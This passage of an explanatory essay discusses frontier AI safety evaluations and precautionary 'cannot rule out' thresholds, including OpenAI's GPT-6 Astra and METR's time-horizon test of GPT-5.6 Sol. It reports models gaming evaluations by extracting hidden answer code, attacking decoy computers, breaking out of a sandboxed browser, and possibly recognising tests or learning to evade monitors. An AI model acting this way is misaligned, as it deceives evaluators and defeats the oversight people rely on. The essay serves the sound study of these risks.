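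The system worked most clearly with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capability from preliminary tests. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this preliminary evidence as one of two reasons for strengthening safeguards during training. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

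OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of its ability to exploit known flaws. Because Astra might have encountered those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent ones, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a protected web browser and took control of the computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. For the 25 days in between, the company had treated not knowing whether Astra was Critical as a reason for protection, and the later evidence supported that choice.

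The same post describes decoys that OpenAI set up to test whether a model would attack the surrounding computers when its task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI does not give the number of tests. By the rule for clean records, even 100 tests without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Astra may also have recognised the test. According to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, OpenAI still worries that models recognise tests and change their behaviour.

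### Three results and no measurement

An evaluation can also fail to produce a usable number. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon" in June. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

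| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | More than 270 | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts with cheating removed all data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Publishing only the 11.3 would have presented an unknown as a moderate and fairly reassuring figure.

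METR nevertheless judged that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on scores that OpenAI supplied from other tests and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is close to Bayesian reasoning, with the trend as the prior, and it shows that evaluators can reach a judgment even when one test is inconclusive. That judgment is less reliable if the model departs from the trend.

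METR also warns against taking comfort from a lack of bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR adds that OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

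### When the evidence for precaution is weak

A rule based on "cannot rule out" can impose real burdens based on weak evidence. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on OpenAI's consistency test and its predecessor scored 87%, a difference of about one challenge out of 34, although OpenAI also considered other evidence. No test can completely rule out a rare ability, so a strict reading of the rule would restrict every model forever. Those restrictions can also affect legitimate users. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems.

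Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who could not say for sure that ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without safeguards. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the rating as an example for other developers.

Expected loss partly supports this reply. With the same losses as for the unseen cell, 1 for the precaution and 500 for the harm, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.2%, so a Bayesian would often act on weak evidence too. But at 0.1% they would not be worthwhile, and "cannot rule out" would still apply. The rule therefore needs a stated test that a harmless model would fail. Both companies had something like this, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the models before GPT-5.3-Codex did not trigger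 the stricter safeguards.

More seriously, developers choose the tests, the thresholds and the safeguards. A blogger reviewing the 2025 release, *ChatGPT Agent*, objects that OpenAI's security standard for High models is so vague that outsiders cannot check whether the company meets it. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic has warned that test results can change with details such as whether questions are multiple-choice.

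The wording of a safety finding also matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model below the threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but "with some uncertainty". It also raises its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. A reader could not tell that reason from the word "low" alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. This describes what the testers found, which is weaker than a finding that the model lacks the ability, and Anthropic paired it with a temporarily wider safety margin. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments about known and unknown misalignment, much as ISO 21448 separates known and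 unknown scenarios.

Since October 2026, both companies have announced further precautions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, including METR, that will assess its models and safeguards from within the company. METR had argued in June that checking whether models are evading the monitors requires deep access of this kind.

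Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident or well-founded concern had prompted the delay. The company wants better protection against theft and higher alignment standards before training starts. Anthropic itself will judge whether it has made enough progress by January, and it may extend the delay if it has not.
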